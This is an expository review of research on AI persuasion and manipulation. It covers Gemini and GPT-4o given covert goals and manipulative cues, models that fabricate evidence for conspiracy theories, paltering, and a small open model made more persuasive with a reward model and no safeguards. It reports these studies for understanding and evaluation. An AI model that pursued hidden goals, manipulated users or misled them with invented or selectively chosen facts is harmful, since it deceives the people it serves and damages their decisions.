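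Another answer rests on incentives. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues that distinguishes incentives from intent and lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as aspects of AI manipulation. Suppose the shop trains its model by rewarding it for each sale. Training makes the model more likely to use wording that preceded a sale, so if frightening people leads to more sales, the model will learn to do it even though nobody chose that. The incentive gives testers a reason to look for manipulation, but they still have to check whether the model learned it.

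One could also ask what function the frightening figures serve. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* recommends studying non-accidental influence, because motives are a poor guide to digital systems. If the chatbot mentions deaths from hip fractures once, because a customer asked, any fright it causes is accidental. If the shop tests several versions and keeps the one with the figures because it sells more, the fright helps explain why the figures are there. This fits Klenk's account well, since indifference in his sense requires no feelings, only that the customer's reasons play no part in explaining what the chatbot tells her.

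The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues disregards intent, so testers can check a transcript for exploited biases or misrepresented information without settling whether the model has a mind. They cannot use it to decide whom to blame, because blame depends on what the people who built and deployed the system wanted, knew or should have checked.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which persuasion can harm someone. Process harm lies in how the persuader influences her, and outcome harm in what happens to her as a result. If the supplement chatbot frightens its customer into buying harmless tablets that she can easily afford, it may cause process harm and almost no outcome harm. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when a parent hears excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know that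 the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Outcomes alone do not seem to explain what is wrong with manipulation. If they did, manipulating people for their own good would not be wrong at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes most people find implausible. It describes a man who manipulates a friend to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. He may be justified, but it still seems he should have used an honest method if he had one. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a moral reason against it even when other reasons outweigh it.

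The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it interferes with a person's autonomy, her ability to make her own decisions. But the friend had already decided to leave, and the manipulation helped her keep to that decision. Defenders can reply that the manipulation still briefly overrode her judgement, even if it left her freer in the end.

Cohen rejects the presumption against manipulation and argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use non-rational influence all the time to calm someone's nerves or get through an awkward conversation. But he counts far more influence as manipulation than most philosophers do, so his disagreement with them is partly about what the word means. Few people who object to the supplement chatbot would object to a host who flatters a shy guest.

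Measuring process harm is also useful because a company can observe how its model behaves before releasing it, but cannot yet observe what will happen to users. This is one reason Akbulut and colleagues measure both kinds of harm. EU law, however, defines prohibited manipulation mainly by significant harm.

### McKenna on whether persuasive AI threatens rationality

If manipulation is wrong because of what it does to people's reasoning, a chatbot that gives only good reasons might seem to do nothing wrong. McKenna examines this case, setting aside misinformation and malicious users to focus on systems that offer real arguments for conclusions their suppliers accept. He considers several versions of what he calls the Rationality Argument, which holds that such systems would make people's beliefs less rational.

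The simplest version is that letting an AI change one's mind is irrational. McKenna imagines someone who hears a chatbot's arguments for lower taxes on the rich, thinks about them and becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. Whether or not lower taxes are a good idea, this person has only responded to new evidence, as rational people do.

A better version concerns trust. People often cannot check the figures in an argument, so they judge whether its source is reliable, and it may be unclear how to judge the reliability of an AI. McKenna replies that although AI systems make things up and have biases, people also lie and make mistakes. The argument would need to show that AI is typically much less reliable than people, and he sees no reason to believe this.

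The most cautious version of the claim is that a belief formed with AI is less rational than one formed in some other way. McKenna considers two other ways, thinking alone and asking other people. Thinking alone is impossible for most people on most subjects, and where it does have an advantage, it may be deeper understanding rather than greater rationality. A well-informed and trustworthy friend would be a better guide to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya than a language model's summary, but an ignorant friend would be a worse one, and few people have a friend who is an expert on everything.

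*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is less optimistic. It argues that future AI may be far more persuasive than people without being reliably truthful, and that its arguments would then give people a reason to doubt beliefs they had formed through argument. Philosophers call this kind of reason an undercutting defeater. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it can no longer rely on how it looks, though she has no proof that it isn't red. Similarly, if AI can make false conclusions sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds becomes weak evidence for its conclusion.

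Who is right depends on how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones. The contest between AI and human persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence that they do this poorly, since the people being persuaded hardly noticed false claims. It also supersedes McKenna's estimate that AI was about as persuasive as people. But McKenna's replies still hold for a reliably accurate system, because good reasons do not become bad ones by being very persuasive.

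McKenna is more worried about who supplies the arguments. He compares AI persuaders to the Sophists of ancient Greece, teachers of rhetoric who would argue either side for a fee. Only a few companies can afford to build such systems, and they could produce enough arguments to crowd out everyone else's. A person might then respond rationally to every argument she saw and still form a one-sided view, because the companies had decided which ones she would see. Whatever account of manipulation we use, we could not find this wrong by examining a single conversation.

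### Testing Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm and outcome harm separately when they tested Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in three countries. They assessed process harm by counting how often the model used manipulative cues, which they call its propensity, and outcome harm by measuring whether it changed people's minds and actions, which they call its efficacy.

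They chose eight cues from the list by El-Sayed and colleagues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The invented examples below show how the supplement chatbot might use each cue.

| Cue | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Your daughter will have to give up work to nurse you. |
| Appeal to fear | A fall could end your independence overnight. |
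| Othering and maligning | The people who mock supplements despise women like you. |
| Doubt about one's environment | You can't trust what your doctor tells you. |
| Doubt about one's perception | You only imagine that your bones feel strong. |
| False promise | You will never break a bone again. |
| Pressure to conform | Everyone else your age takes these. |
| False urgency or scarcity | We have three bottles left. (The warehouse is full.) |

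The control group read information cards, and everyone else exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a covert goal. In one version the model was also instructed to use manipulative cues, while in the other it was not given those cues and was instructed not to deceive people or invent information.

The researchers counted cues only in the public policy experiments, using a language model whose judgements they had first compared with those of human raters. The model being tested used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a covert goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues in both cases.

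More than three times as many replies contained cues in the first version as in the second, yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. Both did better than the cards at strengthening and reversing views and at getting people to sign petitions. Results in the other domains were less consistent. In finance, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 or its equivalent between a steady fund and a riskier one. The model instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's preferences than the other version, but it was no better at reversing them or at getting people to invest part of their bonus.

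The health experiments came closest to the supplement case. Participants chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleep aid that worked quickly but could leave them groggy and another that worked slowly with less risk. They could also give up part of their bonus for a short trial. The model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did, while the version with instructions to manipulate reversed more preferences than either. The cards may have been persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Nobody counted cues in these conversations, so the results cannot show whether fear helped to sell the supplements.

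In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned some group or made them doubt their environment. These correlations are weak evidence of the cues' effects, because the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues or correct for testing many correlations at once. The model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting it.

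Results also varied between countries, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A test in one country or on one subject is therefore a poor guide to how a model will affect people elsewhere.

The 8.8 per cent figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. If hiding one's intention is enough, the model manipulated everyone it talked to in both versions, including people who never encountered a cue. If manipulation requires provoking unsuitable emotions, some of the appeals to fear may not have been manipulative, because fear is a suitable response to a few policies.

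### A hidden goal in shopping and personal advice

The choices in the Google study had no clearly right answer, but Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people choices with one best option and three harmful ones. About half the participants made financial choices, such as which weight-loss medication or fitness tracker to buy. The harmful products included one that did not exist, one over budget and one whose subscription fees would add up. The other participants decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work. The best option was to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

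Participants rated the options before and after exchanging at least ten messages with GPT-4o. One group talked to a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had a hidden goal. It was told it would earn 100 points if the participant chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

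| | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: choices that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: choices that shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: participants who mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: choices that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: choices that shifted to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
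| Emotional: participants who mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The hidden goal made a large difference, yet most people still called the adviser helpful. Few mentioned any sign of influence, although the researchers had not asked about it directly. This is the kind of case the hidden-influence account describes best, because people who think an adviser is on their side have little reason to examine its motives.

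The list of tactics barely increased the number of harmful choices, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the instructions for the adviser without the list also told it to consider the vulnerabilities that went with each participant's personality before choosing a strategy. The result shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of tactics, but it may still have used some.

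The adviser that had the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In the financial conversations, 82 per cent of its replies promised enjoyment, diverted attention from drawbacks, presented drawbacks as benefits or used charm. Only 2.4 per cent tried to make the participant feel guilty. None of the four common tactics is among Google's eight cues, so a model with a low count of those cues might still manipulate people through pleasant tactics.

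The choices were imaginary, and participants acted out a customer's needs instead of spending their own money. They may have followed the adviser more readily than they would have with a real illness or bank balance. The count of harmful shifts also includes people who moved from one harmful option to another, so it overstates how many people the adviser talked out of a good decision. The drop in shifts to the best option, from nearly a third to about one in twenty in the financial choices, is clearer evidence of harm.

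### Why efficacy figures mix manipulation with ordinary persuasion

A measure of changed minds cannot show how much of the change came from manipulation. Suppose 10 in 100 customers buy the bone supplement without talking to the chatbot, and 40 in 100 buy it after a conversation, so the experiment measures an effect of 30 percentage points. Manipulation added 5 of those points if an honest version that gave only relevant and balanced facts would have sold the supplement to 35 in 100, but 28 of them if the honest version would have sold it to 12.

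To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the manipulative chatbot with an honest one selling the same product. Sabour and colleagues compared theirs with an adviser that had no product to sell, so their figures combine the effect of manipulation with that of any legitimate arguments for the harmful options. Akbulut and colleagues came closer, because both versions of their model argued for the same goal, but the version without instructions to manipulate still concealed its goal and sometimes used the cues.

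The view that manipulation is wrong in itself does not depend on these figures. If the supplement chatbot tries to frighten a customer and she laughs at it, it has still treated her as someone to frighten rather than inform. Anyone who accepts the idea of process harm has reason to object to those 8.8 per cent of replies, whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

The figures do count against the stronger claim that manipulation is what makes AI persuasive. Asking Gemini to use manipulative cues often made it no more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well. A company that banned all eight cues might therefore still have an equally persuasive model.

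Accounts of manipulation differ on whether such a model would still be manipulative. Suppose the supplement chatbot drops its frightening figures and answers each of the customer's doubts with a dozen facts about bones, because long answers sell. It hides nothing from her, and all the facts may be true. Under Noggle's account, it would be manipulating her only if she took the length of the answers as proof of their quality, or made some other mistake because of them. Under Klenk's definition, it is manipulating her even if she makes no mistake, because it would give her the same facts whether or not they were good reasons to buy.

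## The view that AI persuasion can leave people better informed

A chatbot that can answer every doubt with a dozen facts could also help people who hold false beliefs. On the hopeful view, many of these beliefs persist because nobody has given the believer a good enough answer. Few humans can answer a conspiracy theorist point by point, because believers have different reasons and nobody knows the details of every theory. A language model can draw on material about most of these theories and keep replying for as long as the believer likes.

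Some people, for example, think the September 11 attacks were an inside job because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. In an interview carried by To Vima, David Rand explains that a chatbot can reply that steel does not have to melt for a building to fall. Steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fires in the towers burned that hot.

### The 2024 experiments

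Influential theories in psychology hold that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had used evidence that was too weak or too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model restated the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the belief or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated.

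Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, which would have taken a participant who began at 80 down to 64. The effect was still there two months later. Participants also became less confident in conspiracy theories they had not discussed. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false.

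In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. These data still show the 20 per cent fall and its persistence after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

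### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 result could have had causes other than evidence. Participants might have deferred to a machine they thought neutral, or enjoyed a polite conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by repeating the conversation with 1,290 believers and changing one feature for each group.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
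|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Some of the others may have mattered a little, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. It also cannot separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning, because the researchers removed both at once and the model told more stories instead.

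In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about something else. A single message written for the participant had about 79 per cent of the conversation's effect. The benefit therefore seems to come more from a good answer to the believer's own reasons than from the back-and-forth.

Costello and colleagues then pooled this experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. That is hard to explain if people were merely deferring to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method works even when people think the AI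 is a human. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points in that study, and belief in other unsupported ideas by about six.

### Other beliefs and recent events

Most of these trials come from one group of researchers, so work by others is especially useful. A European team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that chatbots reduced such beliefs despite, rather than because of, being seen as AI. The original group has also tried harder cases. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations reduced their confidence in those claims, and the drop was largest among the firmest believers. Arguments tailored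 to participants' values worked about as well as those tailored to their information, which suggests there may be more than one way to present a correction.

Old conspiracy theories are the easiest test of AI persuasion, since people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Conversations with a language model lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with the control groups. They also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did.

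Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on advising participants to wait for it. Participants became less sure that there was a conspiracy but no more trusting of the official explanation. That may be the right response to an event that investigators had barely begun to explain.

The lasting effects were mixed. Two months later, after a second apparent attempt on Trump's life, people who had taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the new attempt would be hidden from the public. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, though participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

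These effects are large for the field. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz pooled 273 results from 27,996 people who received interventions of all kinds. The average effect was positive but small, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Interventions that examined a theory's specific dates and numbers, or offered another explanation of the event, worked better than those that encouraged scepticism in general. A chatbot can do both for whatever theory a person believes.

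### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all these trials, the model argued for the better-supported side. If people change their minds because they recognise good evidence, a model that argues for a false theory should be less persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with an initial belief between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking program rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

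The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training, and the second used the ordinary version. Both versions were allowed to invent evidence. In the third, the ordinary version was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models, which were also allowed to lie.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
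|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, participants even rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger. They may have preferred it because it agreed with their existing suspicions. This fits the weak link between accuracy and persuasion in the contest between AI and expert human persuaders.

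Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes of mind and in what people were willing to say publicly. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking the theory cut the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, while promoting it raised that proportion by at most nine points for any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake, although nobody had to post anything.

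### Accuracy rules, refusals and corrections

The instruction to be accurate reduced the promotion effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. It worked partly by making the model disobey. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average of 4.6 therefore conceals a larger rise where the model did as it was told, of roughly 7.8 points:

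0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

A model can raise belief in a false theory with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. For example, a chatbot could make a drug company look guilty of hiding deaths by mentioning a real fine and a delayed report but omitting the later trials that found the drug safe. Fact-checkers who examined each claim separately would find no errors. When ordinary GPT-4o promoted false theories, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

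OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also in the fourth experiment, tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21.4 per cent of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. The other three models tried to promote the theory in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. Developers can evidently build a model that resists instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but in early 2026 most had not. An accuracy rule in a prompt also offers little protection against someone who writes their own prompt, and training a model to be more persuasive can make it less accurate.

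Corrections worked well in the first experiment. After conversations in which a chatbot promoted a belief, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Conditions were close to ideal because the correction came within minutes and the second chatbot had the whole transcript, including the first one's instructions. Outside the experiment, people would have to suspect they had been misled before they sought a correction.

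### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an economic model to show how much power a persuader can have without lying. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report its result honestly.

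Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a worse investigation, one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge works out the chance that it is right by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

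P(guilty | result points to guilt) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100, though she knows that half of those 60 are innocent and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions without lying.

The prosecutor's evidence does not make the judge's decisions more accurate. She would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants if she had acquitted everyone, as she would have done without the evidence, and she is still right about only 70 with it, made up of the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts. A perfect investigation would have made her right about all 100. Her beliefs are accurate in that half of the people she thinks are 50 per cent likely to be guilty really are, but the prosecutor has withheld the information that would have improved her decisions.

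The prosecutor's power is limited because honest evidence cannot change the judge's beliefs on average. She is 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages to her original 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on what he can make her believe. Since she convicts only defendants who are at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty, he can get at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60 per cent convicted. If she insisted on being 90 per cent sure, he could get at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 33 per cent.

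The example depends on strong assumptions, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) sets out. The persuader and the receiver start with the same probabilities. The persuader publicly commits to a way of producing evidence before seeing the result, and the receiver then reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. In the courtroom version, the judge also has no evidence of her own. Economists have relaxed some of these conditions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who knows how many defendants the court convicts but not how many are guilty. Robertson finds that a prosecutor still gains when the judge dreads convicting the innocent, provided he does not underestimate her dread.

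A chatbot's choice of which facts to mention resembles the prosecutor's choice of investigation, but its makers rarely disclose how it chooses them. A user who assumes the facts are a fair sample could be misled more badly than the judge, who knows which investigation the prosecutor chose. A suspicious user might treat every omission as a bad sign and be harder to persuade. The model is also hard to apply in practice because it requires a list of all possible states of the world, which, as Tadepalli points out in *Bayesian persuasion*, nobody can produce for most real questions.

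Cheng and You tested language models in this kind of game and found that stronger models gained more by choosing what to reveal. But the receivers were also language models. Forty-five people checked transcripts to judge whether the receivers' beliefs changed sensibly, which is much weaker evidence than persuading those people would have been.

### Whether a lower rating means a better-informed person

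Someone can become less confident in a false claim without understanding why it is false. Wardle and colleagues object to judging persuasion by short-term shifts in attitude. They worry that some users defer to a machine that seems to know everything, and that people who resist a chatbot may end up believing the conspiracy more firmly. The experiments on promoting conspiracies strengthen this criticism, because people who had just been misled reported learning more new information than people who had been told the truth.

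*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to being informed. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 per cent while they were using it. By the fourth week, when they judged new headlines alone straight after a conversation, they were 15.3 per cent less accurate than at the start.

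The researchers conclude that reliance on AI may erode people's ability to detect fake news, but the evidence for that is weak. Each of these tests used only four new items, so chance differences in difficulty could matter, and participants may have been tired after the conversations. Their accuracy on the items they judged before each conversation did not change significantly. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that the conversations taught no lasting skill. Other methods do teach one, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites evidence that people judge sources better after learning lateral reading, the fact-checker's habit of leaving a web page to see what others say about it.

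Defenders of debunking can reply that correcting a belief is worthwhile even if it teaches no general skill. A patient who learns from a pharmacist that antibiotics don't cure colds is better informed, though she may be no better at judging the next medical claim. They can also point out that the 2024 effect lasted two months, which is more than a momentary change of attitude, and that removing the evidence eliminated most of it. But the patient is better informed only because the pharmacist was right. Rating her confidence before and after the conversation would not show whether he was, so researchers also have to check what the persuader said and left out.

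## Which strategies do the persuading

The hopeful view depends on AI changing minds with evidence, while many fears about manipulation assume that AI relies on psychological technique. Researchers disagree similarly about how people persuade each other. Some psychologists argue that people resist facts that threaten their political group, so a persuader does better to appeal to their identity and values. Other researchers, including the political scientist Alexander Coppock, hold that new information moves most people slightly in its direction, whatever they believed before. Language models make these ideas easier to test because experimenters can vary the model's strategy between conversations and run thousands of them.

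### The strategies and their origins

The best-known list of persuasion strategies comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose 1984 book *Influence* drew on the methods of salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers. His six principles were reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Computer scientists later labelled the strategies people used in recorded conversations. For a 2019 collection called Persuasion for Good, pairs of online workers held 1,017 conversations in which one worker tried to persuade the other to donate to Save the Children. The labels included logical appeals, emotional appeals, personal stories and small first requests.

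Hackenburg and colleagues took most of the strategies in their 2025 study of political persuasion from research on campaigning, and one from the rhetoric of British parliamentary debates. For the later petition study, they used research on getting people to act, including Freedman and Fraser's 1966 work on the "foot in the door", the finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

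The invented messages below show how a chatbot might use each strategy to win support for a pedestrian crossing outside a school.

| Strategy | Invented message | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Drivers hit eleven people on this road last year. | Both studies |
| Stories | One father told me his daughter no longer dares to walk to school. | 2025 study |
| Moral appeals | You value fairness, and children who walk deserve to be as safe as those who are driven. | 2025 study |
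| Social proof | Most of your neighbours already support the crossing. | 2025 study |
| Deep listening | What worries you most about the traffic here? | 2025 study |
| Authority | The county's chief road engineer recommends it. | 2025 study, within a debating strategy |
| Emotion | Picture a six-year-old stuck at the kerb as the lorries go past. | Petition study |
| Commitment | You agree that children should be safe, so would you put your name to that? | Petition study |
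| Planning | When this chat ends, open the petition page and type your name. | Petition study |
| Identity | You sound like someone who acts on her beliefs. | Petition study |
| Anticipated regret | How would you feel if a child were hurt and you hadn't signed? | Petition study |
| Reciprocity | I found you those bus times, so would you read our petition? | Neither study |

A single message can belong to several categories. The statement that there were eleven accidents is factual, but it may also frighten a parent. When researchers tell a model to use facts, they are therefore testing the effect of that instruction, and the resulting conversations may contain other strategies.

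### Scale, training, instructions and personal data

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest test of what makes AI persuasive. It comprised three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, such as whether Britain should build high-speed rail between distant cities. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, so they could estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

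The same study also found that conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
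|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to companies' leading models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
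| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive on average. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same training in ordinary conversation to a set of open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were both probably much larger.

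The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gap between them probably came from changes in OpenAI's later training. The gap was 3.5 points, larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published the details of that training, so the result doesn't show which part of it made the model more persuasive.

Personal data helped, but by no more than one point with any of the three methods the researchers tried. Other experiments on tailoring have produced both larger and smaller effects.

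### How a reward model picks the more persuasive reply

The researchers tried to make models more persuasive in two ways. They trained them on about 9,000 successful conversations to imitate what had worked, but this training had no detectable effect on persuasion. They also added a reward model, a second program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be.

To build it, they used 56,283 earlier conversations after which participants had rated the issue again. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final persuasive effect from each fragment. The model also had to predict the participant's next message, whether she would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how she would rate the conversation. The extra tasks were meant to stop it from learning accidental features of the training conversations.

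Suppose a participant then tells the chatbot that high-speed rail costs too much. The chatbot writes 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment. One might sympathise about the cost, another might compare it with that of a motorway, and a third might describe what a new line did for a town in Spain. For each reply, the reward model uses the conversation so far to predict how far her opinion will have moved by the end. If it predicts six points for sympathy, nine for the motorway and seven for the Spanish town, she sees only the motorway comparison. The process repeats when she answers.

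This process makes the chatbot more persuasive by keeping its weaker replies from the participant, without changing the chatbot itself, so it works only if the replies differ. If their persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical reply, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so generating more replies would bring little further benefit. The researchers suggest that one reason the gain was smaller for the companies' leading models is that their replies may have been more alike.

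The method's most worrying result came when Hackenburg and colleagues added the reward model to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about six points to about nine, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader with modest resources could therefore have come close to a leading model of the time without getting past a company's safeguards. Someone would still have to collect the training conversations, which required a large experiment.

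### More facts, more persuasion

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective was to offer evidence the participant was unlikely to know and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy did 1.4 points better than the basic instruction, while moral appeals and deep listening did worse than it. Similarly, instructions to use manipulative cues often added little in Google's tests of Gemini.

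Deep listening may have failed partly because it left less room for argument. The model had to ask open questions and reflect the answers back before it offered any reasons. In one set of conversations, participants changed their minds less with the listening chatbot than with the one using information. They apparently didn't mind the questions, since they wrote an average of 7.9 messages to the listening chatbot and 6.8 to the other.

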